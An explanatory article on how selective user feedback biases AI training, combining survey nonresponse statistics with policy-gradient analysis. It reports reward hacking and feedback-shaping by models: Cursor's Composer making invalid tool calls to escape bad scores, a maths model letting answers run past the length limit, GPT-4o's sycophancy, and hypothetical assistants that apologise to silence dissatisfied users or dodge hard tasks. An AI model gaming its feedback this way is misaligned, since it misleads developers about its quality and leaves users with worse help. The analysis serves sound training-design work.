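# AI agents that shape which feedback they receive, and how this biases what they learn

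## How AI systems learn from people who may not answer

Companies that run AI assistants train new versions partly on how people reacted to the current one. Suppose someone asks an assistant for a spreadsheet formula that adds up the sales made in March, and the assistant supplies one. The user might press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, type that the formula gives an error, or copy it without comment. Quite possibly the user just closes the window, leaving the company with no verdict on the answer. The company later trains a new version on whatever it did record.

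Feedback here means any human response that a developer uses to train or evaluate a system, including ratings, comparisons, corrections, and behaviour such as keeping an edit. Silence means an interaction for which the developer recorded no feedback. Silence is not equally common after good and bad answers, so it does more than make the data scarcer. The assistant's own conduct is one of the things that affect this imbalance.

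### From ratings to a new model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer starts with a language model that can already write fluent answers. The model produces two responses to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. After many such comparisons, the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which responses people would pick. It gives each response to a prompt a numerical score, and training adjusts it until the responses people preferred tend to score higher. The first model then answers new prompts, the reward model scores those answers, and the developer updates the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The model being updated is called the policy, a general term for the rule an agent uses to choose what to do.

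*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) describes the same procedure formally. The developer has no access to the true reward function, which would give the worth of every action in every situation, and so optimises the policy against an estimate learned from people. This estimate, called a reward model, will score any response, including kinds that nobody rated, by extrapolating from the ratings received. An error in the sample of ratings therefore spreads to responses outside the sample.

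Commercial systems mix several sources of reward. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company weighs whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its written rules, and whether users like them. For an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, OpenAI added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Three days after release, it began to withdraw the update because the model had become too eager to please. OpenAI judged that the new signal had probably contributed. Developers now also train on synthetic data generated from written principles, but *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, describes human feedback as still central to this stage of training.

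### Annotators and users

In the classic form of RLHF, paid annotators compare responses. The developer chooses the items, and the annotators' job is to rate all of them. Annotators can be careless or unlike the eventual users, but whether a response gets rated depends very little on the response itself. Annotators are also slow and expensive, and they judge answers to questions they did not ask.

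The person who asked a question knows things that nobody else does. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, took real conversations in which a user had objected to an answer, and had two models revise the answer with and without seeing the objection. The larger model resolved the issue in 89% of cases with the objection and 70% without it, while the smaller one resolved 53% and 26%. Another model judged the revisions, and it agreed only weakly with human judges on these conversations, so the exact gains are uncertain. In a companion experiment, the researchers planted the errors and used a model to write simulated feedback. Feedback again helped both models, and the model's judgements agreed well with human ones.

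But users can ignore the rating buttons, and they usually do. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of logs, from March to May 2025, for a coding assistant used by Google's engineers. The 372 regular users in the sample produced about 36,000 turns and rated about 200 of them, or 0.6%. About 2% of conversations contained any rating. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) counted 65 presses of the dislike button in 40,000 sessions with a consumer assistant at Tencent, or 0.16%. That is close to the reaction rate of about 0.1% at Meta, though the Tencent users had volunteered their logs for research and might be more forthcoming than most. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites earlier work that puts the rate at 1–3% of users. These rates count different things (turns, sessions, people, and in Tencent's case only dislikes),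 so they can't be used to rank the products, but none is above 3%.

People may not give feedback because pressing a button interrupts their work and does almost nothing to get the task done. Sometimes they cannot find the button. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 32 products and features that ask for feedback, including ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, and found entry points that were hard to discover, unclear wording and little thought for what users get out of giving feedback.

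### What the buttons bring in

The design of the buttons may also affect what people report. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 early users of ChatGPT in May 2023, most of whom had given feedback through its interface. Of all respondents, 76% had used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, 63% had compared a regenerated answer with the previous one, and 29% had written a comment. People who wrote comments did so mainly to contribute to AI development, to remark on their own use, or to report a fault. Social and ethical concerns came last among the listed motives, although OpenAI had asked for reports of harmful outputs when it launched ChatGPT.

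Cooper and Zafiroglu attribute this pattern to the feedback format, which they argue encourages quick, frequent remarks about performance. The interface collected one person's verdict on one answer, and users could not discuss it with each other or revise it after learning more. This explanation is plausible, but the study did not include a different interface for comparison, and people who volunteer feedback may care most about performance to begin with.

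The survey also can't provide a reliable response rate. Among respondents who had used the thumbs buttons, 53% said they did so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT, which is far higher than Google's logs would suggest. The most likely explanation is that Cooper and Zafiroglu, who recruited partly in forums for active ChatGPT users and AI developers, reached people who give feedback unusually often.

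### Reading feedback from behaviour

Since ratings are so scarce, developers also look at things people do for other reasons, such as copying an answer or asking the same question again. What developers infer from these actions is usually called implicit feedback, while a judgement that a person gives deliberately, such as a thumbs-down, is called explicit feedback.

Implicit feedback is far more common than ratings. Nam and colleagues ran automated sentiment analysis on each message that followed an answer, and found a positive or negative tone in about 8% of all turns, more than 13 times the share with a thumbs rating. Most of these turns were negative. Hong and colleagues searched their 40,000 sessions for repeated questions, rephrasings, complaints, dismissals and replies that came too fast for the user to have read the answer. They found over 16,000 of these, roughly 250 for every press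 of the dislike button.

Implicit feedback, such as copying or sharing an answer, is also harder to interpret. Someone who shares an answer may be pleased with it or about to complain about it. Even a large supply of these signals doesn't solve the problem of silence, because behaviour is selective too. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) gives copying as an example. People who ask factual questions often copy an answer that satisfies them, but people in open-ended conversation rarely copy anything, however happy they are. A developer who treated copying as approval and its absence as disapproval would conclude that the assistant is bad at conversation.

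Satisfied users in particular leave little feedback. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found positive feedback in only 1.25% of user messages, and explains that people often stop once they have what they want. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) also found that praise was rare in two public collections of chat logs, while later messages frequently contained complaints. The sentiment method can miss satisfied users too, because about a third of the conversations at Google consisted of a single prompt, with no later message to analyse. In those conversations, an engineer who got a perfect answer and left looks the same as one who gave up.

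### Who trains on it, and how often

OpenAI states that it has trained on users' ratings. For other large developers, the public evidence mostly shows what their policies permit. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) read the privacy policies in force in May 2025 at Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and concluded that all six appear to train on users' chats by default.

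AI companies often apply different training rules to conversations that users rate. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* allows the company to train on an entire conversation if the user gives a thumbs up or thumbs down, even if that user has opted out of training. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, if a user has switched off the setting that saves activity, Google does not use their chats to improve its models unless they submit feedback, in which case it collects up to the last 24 hours of chats. For business customers, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* rules out training by default but makes an exception for conversations that a user has rated, which the company stores for up to five years. These policies don't specify how much weight a rating carries in training, but they mean that for many people, only rated conversations can enter the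 training data.

Developers also differ in how often they repeat the cycle. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes a much faster cycle for Tab, a model in the code editor Cursor that predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion to accept or ignore. Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version to users and gather the data for the next training step. It works this quickly because each update uses the current model's own actions to estimate which actions would raise the reward, and data from an older version makes that estimate less reliable.

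The reward for Tab shows how feedback can govern what people get to judge. In the simplified version that Jackson and colleagues give, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, then showing the suggestion has an expected reward of

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

and the best policy shows a suggestion only when *p* is above 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with an acceptance rate 28% higher. Multiply the two (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and the number of accepted suggestions, for the same amount of coding, has hardly moved. What fell was the number that programmers turned down. Cursor wanted this, since a bad suggestion is a distraction. Still, anyone who looked only at the acceptance rate would see a model that had become much better at predicting edits, when a large part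 of the change lay in what it no longer displayed.

In one round of training, a skewed sample of feedback distorts one model. When training is repeated, each round's model collects the feedback for the next, so a habit that changes who responds, or what they respond to, can grow stronger over successive rounds.

### Whether, from whom and when

An agent's behavior can affect whether it receives feedback at all. Cursor encountered this with Composer, its model for longer coding tasks, which it also retrains on live use. Composer has to call tools, for instance to read a file, and Cursor at first discarded every training example with an invalid call. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a bad score. Cursor then counted invalid calls as failures.

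An assistant's behavior can also affect who gives feedback. Suppose an assistant answers spreadsheet questions in financial analysts' jargon, and beginners stop using it while analysts stay. Cooper and Zafiroglu found that daily users of ChatGPT were somewhat more likely than others to have used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, though the association was weak, so the ratings would increasingly come from people whom the jargon suits. A change in who responds is hard to detect from the ratings alone. Sharma and colleagues examined conversations on which Claude's users had submitted feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, and found a rise in conversations with the potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. They could not rule out that the mix of people sending feedback had changed.

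The feedback an agent receives also depends on when the user judges its work. Suppose an assistant writes a spreadsheet formula for March sales that leaves out the 31st. If it asks whether the formula worked as soon as a total appears, the user will probably say yes. If it asks in April, when the accounts don't balance, the same user will say no. Agents that work unattended for hours have more control over this timing, because people first see the work when the agent hands it back.

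In each of these cases, the agent changes the chance that a particular judgement reaches the developer, who then trains the agent on the judgements that arrive. What does a system learn if its own behaviour affects which judgements it is trained on?

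## When missing ratings bias an average

Survey researchers have long dealt with a simpler version of this problem. When some people don't answer a questionnaire, the researchers have to decide whether the average among those who did is a good estimate for everyone. Much of what they have worked out also applies to ratings of an AI system, including a formula for the size of the error.

### The error in an average of volunteers

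Suppose 800 of 1,000 conversations with an assistant leave the user satisfied. Satisfied users press thumbs-up 1% of the time, and dissatisfied users press thumbs-down 5% of the time. (These rates are hypothetical, but real products get about as little feedback.) The developer receives 8 thumbs-up and 10 thumbs-down, and calculates an approval rate of 8 in 18, or 44%, when the true rate is 80%. Every rating is accurate, but the estimate is too low because dissatisfied users are five times as likely to leave one.

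The probability that a given interaction receives feedback is its response propensity. Let *p* be the response propensity of a conversation, and let *y* be the rating its user would give if everyone answered: 1 for satisfied, 0 for dissatisfied. A conversation with twice the propensity is twice as likely to enter the recorded average, so over many conversations that average comes close to

mean(*py*) / mean(*p*).

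The developer wants to know mean(*y*). Subtracting it gives the bias:

bias = [mean(*py*) − mean(*p*) × mean(*y*)] / mean(*p*) = Cov(*p*, *y*) / mean(*p*).

The expression in square brackets is the covariance of propensity and rating. It is positive if conversations with good ratings tend to attract more feedback, negative if they tend to attract less, and zero if propensity and rating have no linear relationship.

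In the example, mean(*p*) is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.018. Only satisfied users have a *y* of 1, so mean(*py*) is 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008. The covariance is therefore 0.008 − 0.018 × 0.8 = −0.0064. Dividing by 0.018 gives −0.356, the gap of about 36 percentage points between 80% and 44%.

### What a response rate can and cannot show

The gap arises because dissatisfied users are five times as likely to answer as satisfied users, not because only 1.8% of users answered. Suppose the developer makes the buttons so prominent that both groups respond 20 times as often, satisfied users at 20% and dissatisfied users at 100%. The overall response rate rises from 1.8% to 36%, but with 160 thumbs-up and 200 thumbs-down, the approval rate is still 44%.

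If both groups instead responded at 1.8%, the approval rate would be unbiased, even though 98.2% of users gave no rating. The developer would get about 18 ratings, and chance would typically put the approval rate about 9 points too high or too low, but this error would shrink with more conversations.

Even with a high response rate, the measured average can be far from the true one. If all 800 satisfied users answered and all 200 dissatisfied users closed the window without answering, the developer would measure 100% approval when the true rate was 80%. But a high response rate does limit the error. When 80% of users answer, the missing 20% cannot move the average by more than 20 points. By contrast, 8 thumbs-up and 10 thumbs-down among 1,000 conversations are compatible with any true approval rate from 0.8% to 99%.

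In real surveys, too, the nonresponse rate is only loosely connected to bias. To measure nonresponse bias, a researcher needs some information about the people who didn't answer, for example from administrative records. Robert Groves and Emilia Peytcheva compiled 59 such studies in 2008 and, according to the US National Academies' summary, found very little correlation between a survey's nonresponse rate and its bias. Raising the response rate with more reminders and interviewers may therefore not reduce bias. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics also tells users of its data that response rates do not relate well to nonresponse bias. These findings are no reassurance about a response rate below 1%, because few of the surveys behind them had rates anywhere near that low.

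Missing responses have recently become a concern in official statistics too. The US unemployment rate comes from the Current Population Survey, whose response rate fell from 90% in 2013 to 82% in February 2020, according to the Atlanta Fed's *More than missing data* (2026). In November 2025, just after a government shutdown, it was 64%, which the think tank Brookings, in *Why did people stop responding to federal economic surveys*, calls the lowest in recent history. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) was so concerned about its Labour Force Survey that it suspended publications based on it from October 2023 to February 2024.

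The British survey's sample size has since recovered more than its response rate. ONS raised the payments to participants, hired interviewers and selected more households. By early 2026 it had about 80,000 responses a quarter, including some carried forward from earlier interviews, up from about 44,000 at the low point in 2023. The margins of error for employment are back in their pre-pandemic range, but ONS figures put the response rate in Great Britain at only 25.1% in the first quarter of 2026. Selecting more households narrows the margins of error by bringing in more responses, but on its own it doesn't remove any bias caused by differences between households that answer and households that don't.

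### Why people stay silent

If the response rate is a poor guide, the developer has to ask what makes people respond. Groves set out several possibilities in 2006. People may respond for reasons unrelated to their opinion, such as having a spare minute, in which case the missing ratings don't bias the average. Or some trait may affect both whether people respond and what they say. Experienced users of an assistant, for example, are more likely to know where the rating buttons are, and they also write clearer requests and so get better answers. Finally, the opinion itself may be the reason for responding, as when someone clicks the thumbs-down button because an answer infuriated them.

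These possibilities correspond to a classification that statisticians use for any missing data. It goes back to Rubin (1976), who asked in *Inference and Missing Data* when an analyst can ignore the process that made the data go missing.

Ratings are *missing completely at random* if whether a rating is missing has nothing to do with the conversation, the user or the rating itself. For example, a fault in the logging software might delete a random tenth of all ratings. The developer then has fewer ratings, but their average is no more likely to be too high than too low.

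Ratings are *missing at random* if whether a user leaves one depends only on things the developer has recorded. Suppose half of 10,000 conversations come from new users, of whom 70% are satisfied and 1% leave a rating. The other half come from experienced users, of whom 90% are satisfied and 3% leave a rating. Within each group, satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to leave one. The developer gets 50 ratings from new users, 35 of them positive, and 150 from experienced users, 135 of them positive. In total, 170 of 200 ratings are positive, or 85%, although the true satisfaction rate is 80%. Because the developer knows which accounts are new, it can correct the estimate to 80% by giving the two groups' approval rates equal weight.

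Ratings are *missing not at random* if a user's silence depends on the rating they would have given, even after the developer has accounted for everything on record. In feedback to an AI system, this is informative silence. In the 1,000 conversations, for example, two users with the same account history may ask the same legal question from the same kind of phone. One gets a wrong answer and presses thumbs-down, while the other gets a right answer and leaves. The button press is the only difference between them in the log.

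The middle term, "missing at random", is unfortunate because new users' silence is not random in the everyday sense. *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?* (Seaman, Galati and colleagues, 2013) found that even statisticians have used the term inconsistently. Which label applies depends on the developer's records as well as on the users. If people could use the assistant without an account, the developer would not know who was new and could not make the correction that gave 80%.

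The developer also cannot tell from the ratings alone whether users' satisfaction affects how likely they are to respond. Eight thumbs-up and ten thumbs-down is the expected result if 800 satisfied users respond at 1% and 200 dissatisfied users respond at 5%. It is also the expected result if there are 444 satisfied and 556 dissatisfied users who all respond at 1.8%. The assistant satisfies 80% of users in the first case and fewer than half in the second. Collecting more ratings of the same kind would not help the developer distinguish the two cases. That requires other information, such as answers from randomly chosen users who are persuaded to reply.

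### Why more ratings may not help

Companies with hundreds of millions of users might hope that sheer volume makes up for some selection. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, worked out how much volume can do. The derivation above used the probability that each user would respond. Meng uses what actually happened, coding each case as 1 if there is a recorded answer and 0 if there isn't. The formula then holds exactly for any dataset, and it splits into three factors:

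error = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × *σ*.

Here *f* is the fraction of cases with a recorded answer, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the answers across all cases, recorded or not. The term *ρ*, which Meng calls the data defect correlation, is the correlation between whether an answer is recorded and its value.

For the 1,000 conversations, *f* is 0.018, which makes the square root about 7.39. Since 80% of the ratings would be 1 and the rest 0, *σ* is √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4. The correlation *ρ* is about −0.12. Multiplying *ρ*, the square root and *σ* gives −0.356 again.

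In many fields a correlation of −0.12 would count as weak. To show what it costs, Meng calculates an effective sample size: how many cases, drawn purely by chance, would give an average with the same mean squared error. When the population is large this is very nearly

*f* / [(1 − *f*) × *ρ*²],

which in the example comes to about 1.3. The developer has 18 ratings and knows roughly as much about average satisfaction as someone who had picked one or two conversations at random and got an honest answer about each.

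If the product grows to a million conversations, with the same share of satisfied users and the same response propensities, it collects 18,000 ratings. *f* and *ρ* are unchanged, so the effective sample size is still 1.3 and the approval rate is still 44%. But the conventional 95% margin of error shrinks from about 23 points either way to about 0.7, because it accounts for the number of ratings but not for how they were selected. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox, in which more data makes us more confident in a wrong answer.

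Random sampling avoids the paradox because it keeps *ρ* close to zero, typically about 1/√*N* in size for a population of *N*. When people decide for themselves whether to answer, nothing keeps the correlation that small. In a large survey before the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between responding and intending to vote for Donald Trump. With a correlation of that size, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, would be no more accurate than a random sample of about 400.

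Nobody can calculate *ρ* from the answers alone, because the dataset includes only people who answered. Pollsters can calculate it after the election, once they have the official count. For most questions, including whether an assistant's users are satisfied, there is never an official count.

Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, repeated the exercise for 2024 with a survey of 60,000 American adults. The organisers had matched respondents to the adult population on traits such as gender and race. Before any weighting against the election result, the survey still understated Trump's vote. State samples ranged from 85 to 4,222 people, but their effective sizes were only between 12 and 22. Texas, with 4,222 respondents, had an effective size of 19, and Wyoming, with 88, had one of 17. These figures include respondents who did not go on to vote, but the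 survey also understated Trump's vote among people with a record of voting.

### Three surveys of the same vaccination campaign

The COVID-19 vaccination campaign gave researchers an unusual chance to check large surveys against a count. In early 2021, several organisations asked American adults whether they had received a first dose, while the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collected the number of doses that state and local offices recorded. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues compared three surveys with the CDC's figures in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (*Nature*, 2021).

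| Survey | Typical number of responses | How it recruited people | Overestimate in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | Through Facebook's news feed | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 every two weeks | By text message and email | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 per round | From a standing panel, recruited by post | 4 points |

The CDC's count was imperfect because some reports of vaccinations arrived late. If it was off by 5%, Facebook's error could have been from 14 to 20 percentage points. Even 14 points is far outside the survey's own margin of error, which was too small to see on a graph. In April 2021, the Facebook survey had an effective sample size of less than 10. Axios–Ipsos's reported intervals contained the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 rounds.

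The bias arises partly because some traits affect both whether people respond and what they answer. People with college degrees were more likely to be vaccinated and more likely to take the Facebook survey, which did not adjust for education and so underrepresented people without a degree by nearly 20 percentage points. But the Census Bureau did adjust for education and race, and its survey still overestimated vaccination by more than 10 points in late May. Something the bureau had not recorded must have made unvaccinated people less likely to take part. Bradley and colleagues suggest politics or rural residence, neither of which the two large surveys adjusted for. Axios–Ipsos recruited its panel more carefully, using a list of postal addresses and lending tablets to members without internet access at home, although there were too few of these offline members to account for most of its advantage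 in accuracy.

The errors of the two large surveys also grew, from a few percentage points in January to their full size in May. Vaccination depended mostly on eligibility in January but mostly on choice by May, and the people who chose it may always have been more likely to answer surveys. If so, the same response habits caused little error in January and much more in May. A developer could see a similar increase in error if an assistant's remaining failures became concentrated among users who never rate its answers.

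Surveys outside the United States have shown errors like the one in *Nature*'s example. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found that in India, a survey with a median of 25,000 responses was off by 37 points on average, while one with 2,700 was off by 14. But small surveys can be inaccurate too. Bradley and colleagues examined three more small or medium-sized surveys, and two of them also missed the CDC's figure. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 surveys in Germany with official vaccination rates for adults under 60. The median error was 9.8 points, and 24 of the surveys were too high by more than chance would explain.

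*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to an early version of the *Nature* paper, objected that the data defect correlation covers only errors from who ends up in the sample, and does not help anyone judge whether a survey is good enough for tracking trends. The first objection is a strong one, because when researchers work backwards from the total error, as Bradley and colleagues did, the result also includes errors from misunderstood questions and false answers, as they acknowledge. The three surveys also worded the question differently. A thumbs-down is similarly ambiguous, since it may reflect a wrong answer, a refusal or an accidental tap. The vaccine data give less support to the objection about trends, because both large surveys made uptake appear to rise faster than it did. The surveys may still have been useful for other comparisons, because a dataset's quality depends on what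 it is used for, and Meng defines the correlation separately for each quantity being estimated.

*A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues, 2025) lists nonresponse among the survey errors that affect the human feedback used to train AI, and points out that collecting more data does not reduce these errors. The argument rests on statistical theory. A developer can accept the point about data size without following the paper's further recommendation to train on stated principles instead of observed preferences.

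### When the thing being rated affects who answers

Survey organisations routinely influence response propensities, and ONS paid people more for that purpose. Unlike a questionnaire, though, an AI system that trains on its ratings changes in ways that make particular ratings more likely, and these changes can affect *p* as well as *y*.

A badly biased average can still show which version of an assistant is better, as long as the propensities stay the same. Suppose a new version satisfies 900 users in 1,000 instead of 800, while satisfied users still respond 1% of the time and dissatisfied users 5%. The developer now receives 9 thumbs-up and 5 thumbs-down, so the approval rate rises from 44% to 64%, although the share of satisfied users rose by only 10 points.

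Suppose instead that the new version satisfies the same 800 users, but apologizes so much for its mistakes that dissatisfied users respond at 2% instead of 5%. There are 8 thumbs-up and 4 thumbs-down, so approval rises to 67%, although no more users are satisfied. Approval can rise even when the assistant gets worse. If only 700 users are satisfied and the other 300 respond at 1%, the developer receives 7 thumbs-up and 3 thumbs-down, and approval is 70%.

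Changing propensities also undermine the usual correction, which is to measure how people respond and adjust for it. Chooi adjusted the 2024 election survey using the data defect correlations from 2016, and the typical error in Trump's share of a state's vote fell from 13 points to 5. Chooi attributes much of that success to how similar the correlations were in the two years, with Trump's supporters about as reluctant to answer in 2024 as in 2016.

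An assistant may change within eight weeks. Suppose the developer has established that users of the old version respond at 1% when satisfied and 5% when dissatisfied. Each thumbs-up then stands for 100 conversations and each thumbs-down for 20, which gives the correct estimate for the old version of 800 satisfied and 200 dissatisfied. The apologetic version gets 8 thumbs-up and 4 thumbs-down, so the same weights give an estimate of 800 satisfied and 80 dissatisfied, or 91% approval, when the true figure is still 80%. To correct this, the developer would have to measure the response rates again for every version, because each round of training can change them.

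## How silence becomes an incentive

When an assistant's apologies keep dissatisfied users from leaving ratings, its approval rate rises even though no more users are satisfied. A developer who trains on those ratings makes apologies more common in the next version. Which habits spread this way depends largely on how the training system treats unrated interactions.

### What a rating does to the policy

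A common way to train on ratings is the policy gradient. The model takes an action *a*, such as an answer, a refusal or a question back to the user, and receives a score *r*. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters to make that action more likely if the score was high and less likely if it was low. To decide what counts as high, it subtracts a baseline *b*, typically an average of other scores. If π(*a*) is the probability that the policy takes the action, one interaction changes the parameters in proportion to

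(*r* − *b*) × ∇ log π(*a*).

The second factor is the direction of change that raises the probability of *a* fastest.

As long as every action gets a score, the choice of baseline *b* doesn't change the average update. Probabilities add up to 1, so an equal bonus for every action has no effect on the policy on average. Han and Hu (2026) show in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* that ∇ log π(*a*) averages exactly zero over the policy's own actions, and so does any constant multiple of it. Developers subtract a baseline to reduce noise. If nine answers in ten earn +1 and the tenth earns −1, the average is 0.8, and subtracting it leaves small updates for the nine and a large one for the tenth.

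The constant stops cancelling once engineers leave some samples out. Han and Hu analyze one such case. The copy of a model that writes the answers can assign them slightly different probabilities than the copy being trained, and engineers sometimes discard answers for which the difference is too large. Discarding the answers that no user rated can break the cancellation in the same way.

### Dropping the silent interactions

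A developer may well drop every interaction without feedback, since there seems to be nothing to learn from it. Let *p*(*a*) be the probability that action *a* receives feedback, and *m*(*a*) the mean of the ratings it does receive. The action now enters training only a fraction *p*(*a*) of the time, and when it does, it contributes *m*(*a*) − *b* on average. Summed over all actions, the average update is

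Σ π(*a*) *p*(*a*) [*m*(*a*) − *b*] ∇ log π(*a*).

With *b* held fixed, this is the gradient of Σ π(*a*) *p*(*a*) [*m*(*a*) − *b*]. Training therefore no longer pushes up the average rating. It pushes up the average of

*p*(*a*) × (*m*(*a*) − *b*).

The same quantity can be written as [*p*(*a*) *m*(*a*) + (1 − *p*(*a*)) *b*] − *b*. The bracketed expression is the average score the action would earn if the developer filled in every missing rating with *b*. Dropping unrated results therefore has the same effect as giving them an average score.

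An action that users rate below average then does better if fewer of them rate it. With *b* at 0.2, an action whose ratings average −0.4 is worth −0.3 when half its users respond and −0.06 when a tenth do. For an action whose ratings average 0.8, the same drop in responses lowers the value from 0.3 to 0.06. Training therefore makes the agent more likely to lower *p* where a bad rating is likely and to raise *p* where a good one is likely, even if the model has no information that ratings exist.

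An action that nobody ever rates produces no updates, so training can't reward it directly. It still becomes more common because training lowers the probability of badly rated actions, and some of that probability shifts to the unrated action.

Much depends on where *b* comes from. Suppose the developer uses the average of the recorded ratings. By the quotient rule of calculus, the average update is then proportional to the gradient of

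Σ π(*a*) *p*(*a*) *m*(*a*) / Σ π(*a*) *p*(*a*),

which is the recorded average itself, mean(*py*)/mean(*p*) in the notation used earlier for surveys. Training raises the approval rate on the dashboard, and satisfying more users is only one way to raise it.

The closest test of this in a language model involved no human feedback. Models learning mathematics often work under a length limit, and a program that marks their answers can't mark one that the limit cuts off. In experiments described in the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), engineers compared three ways of treating these unfinished answers, with a limit of about 8,000 tokens (word fragments):

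- They scored unfinished answers as zero. Fewer answers hit the limit, and overall accuracy rose.
- They dropped unfinished answers and took the baseline from finished ones only. Accuracy among finished answers rose, as the formula predicts, but the share of unfinished answers kept growing and overall accuracy fell. The engineers called this a form of reward hacking, meaning that training had found an unintended way to raise the score.
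- They dropped unfinished answers but counted them as zeros in the baseline. The results fell between the other two. The zeros pull *b* below the average score of finished answers, so finishing pays on average.

Dropping unfinished answers did not make the model better at mathematics either. When the limit was raised to about 32,000 tokens, so that few answers were cut off, all three versions were equally accurate. The engineers suspect that the second version was also hurt by having fewer usable answers in each batch, so selection may not fully explain its results. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) reports a related effect in models that write code. The more unfinished answers the engineers excluded, the faster the answers grew towards the limit. When they excluded all of them, performance in training rose quickly and then declined.

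### A task that succeeds 30% of the time

The coding of silence can reverse which action pays. Take a coding agent that succeeds at a certain hard task 30% of the time, with users who rate every attempt +1 if it works and −1 if it doesn't. An attempt is worth

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4.

The agent can also dodge by doing something that leaves nothing to rate. If the developer drops such episodes and the baseline is 0, a dodge counts as 0, which is better than the attempt's expected score. If the developer instead counts a dodge as a failure, it scores −1 and the attempt becomes the better choice, even though the task and the agent's ability are the same. Jackson and colleagues describe how Cursor made this switch when it began to count Composer's invalid tool calls as failures.

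A higher baseline makes more tasks worth dodging. An attempt that succeeds with probability *q* has an expected rating of 2*q* − 1, so under dropping, dodging is better whenever *q* is below (1 + *b*)/2, where *b* is the baseline. At a baseline of 0, the agent gains by dodging tasks with a success rate below 50%. If its ratings average 0.6, the threshold rises to 80%, so it also gains by dodging some tasks it would usually get right.

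Giving each task its own baseline removes part of this incentive. Many training systems generate several answers to the same prompt and subtract the group's average score from each answer's score. For the hard task, that average would be about −0.4, and an agent that dodged it every time would gain nothing over one that always tried. But an agent that can tell when an attempt is going wrong could still abandon it. If it dodged in exactly the 70% of cases that would have failed, its average would be 0.3 × (1 + 0.4) = 0.42, compared with 0 if it finished every attempt. Counting dodges as failures removes this incentive too, because an abandoned attempt then scores the same as a failed one. In live use, a person who asks a question normally gets one answer, so the developer has no group to average and must compare ratings across different requests or train another model to predict a baseline.

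### Four ways to code silence

For a fuller comparison using thumbs ratings, let *u*(*a*) and *d*(*a*) be the probabilities that an action earns a recorded thumbs-up and a recorded thumbs-down. Then *p* = *u* + *d*, and *m* = (*u* − *d*)/(*u* + *d*). The last column of the table applies each coding to 1,000 conversations with the ordinary assistant (8 thumbs-up, 10 thumbs-down) and 1,000 with the apologetic one (8 thumbs-up, 4 thumbs-down). Each assistant satisfies 800 users.

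| Coding of silence | What training raises | What pays | Ordinary → apologetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | *p*(*m* − *b*) | Escaping ratings likely to fall below *b*, and attracting ratings likely to exceed it | −2 → +4 in total, with *b* = 0 |
| Scored as zero, with only positive reactions recorded | *u* | Getting pleased users to react | 8 → 8 in total |
| Counted as a failure (−1) | 2*u* − 1 | Getting pleased users to react | −984 → −984 in total |
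| Estimated by a reward model fitted to answered cases only | *m* | Making dissatisfied users less likely to respond than satisfied ones | −0.11 → +0.33 per rating |

The second and third codings create the same incentive. Both include every interaction, so subtracting a constant doesn't change the incentive, and doubling *u* only makes the updates larger. Neither coding rewards apologies that keep dissatisfied users quiet, because both score a thumbs-down the same as silence. If a developer instead scores silence as 0 and a thumbs-down as −1, training does reward these apologies, because it raises *u* − *d*, as it would if the developer had dropped the silent cases with *b* at 0.

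Both codings instead reward whatever gets people to react. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes Meta's system, which labels a response 1 if the user gave it a Love reaction and 0 otherwise. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* models such a record as the product of whether the user liked the response and whether the user acts on it. A model trained on the record learns that product. In the running example, 80% of users are satisfied and 1% of those react, so *u* is 0.8%. Because so few users react, the assistant can raise *u* more by prompting reactions than by improving its responses. Satisfying everyone would raise *u* to 1%, while persuading twice as many satisfied users to press the button would raise it to 1.6%.

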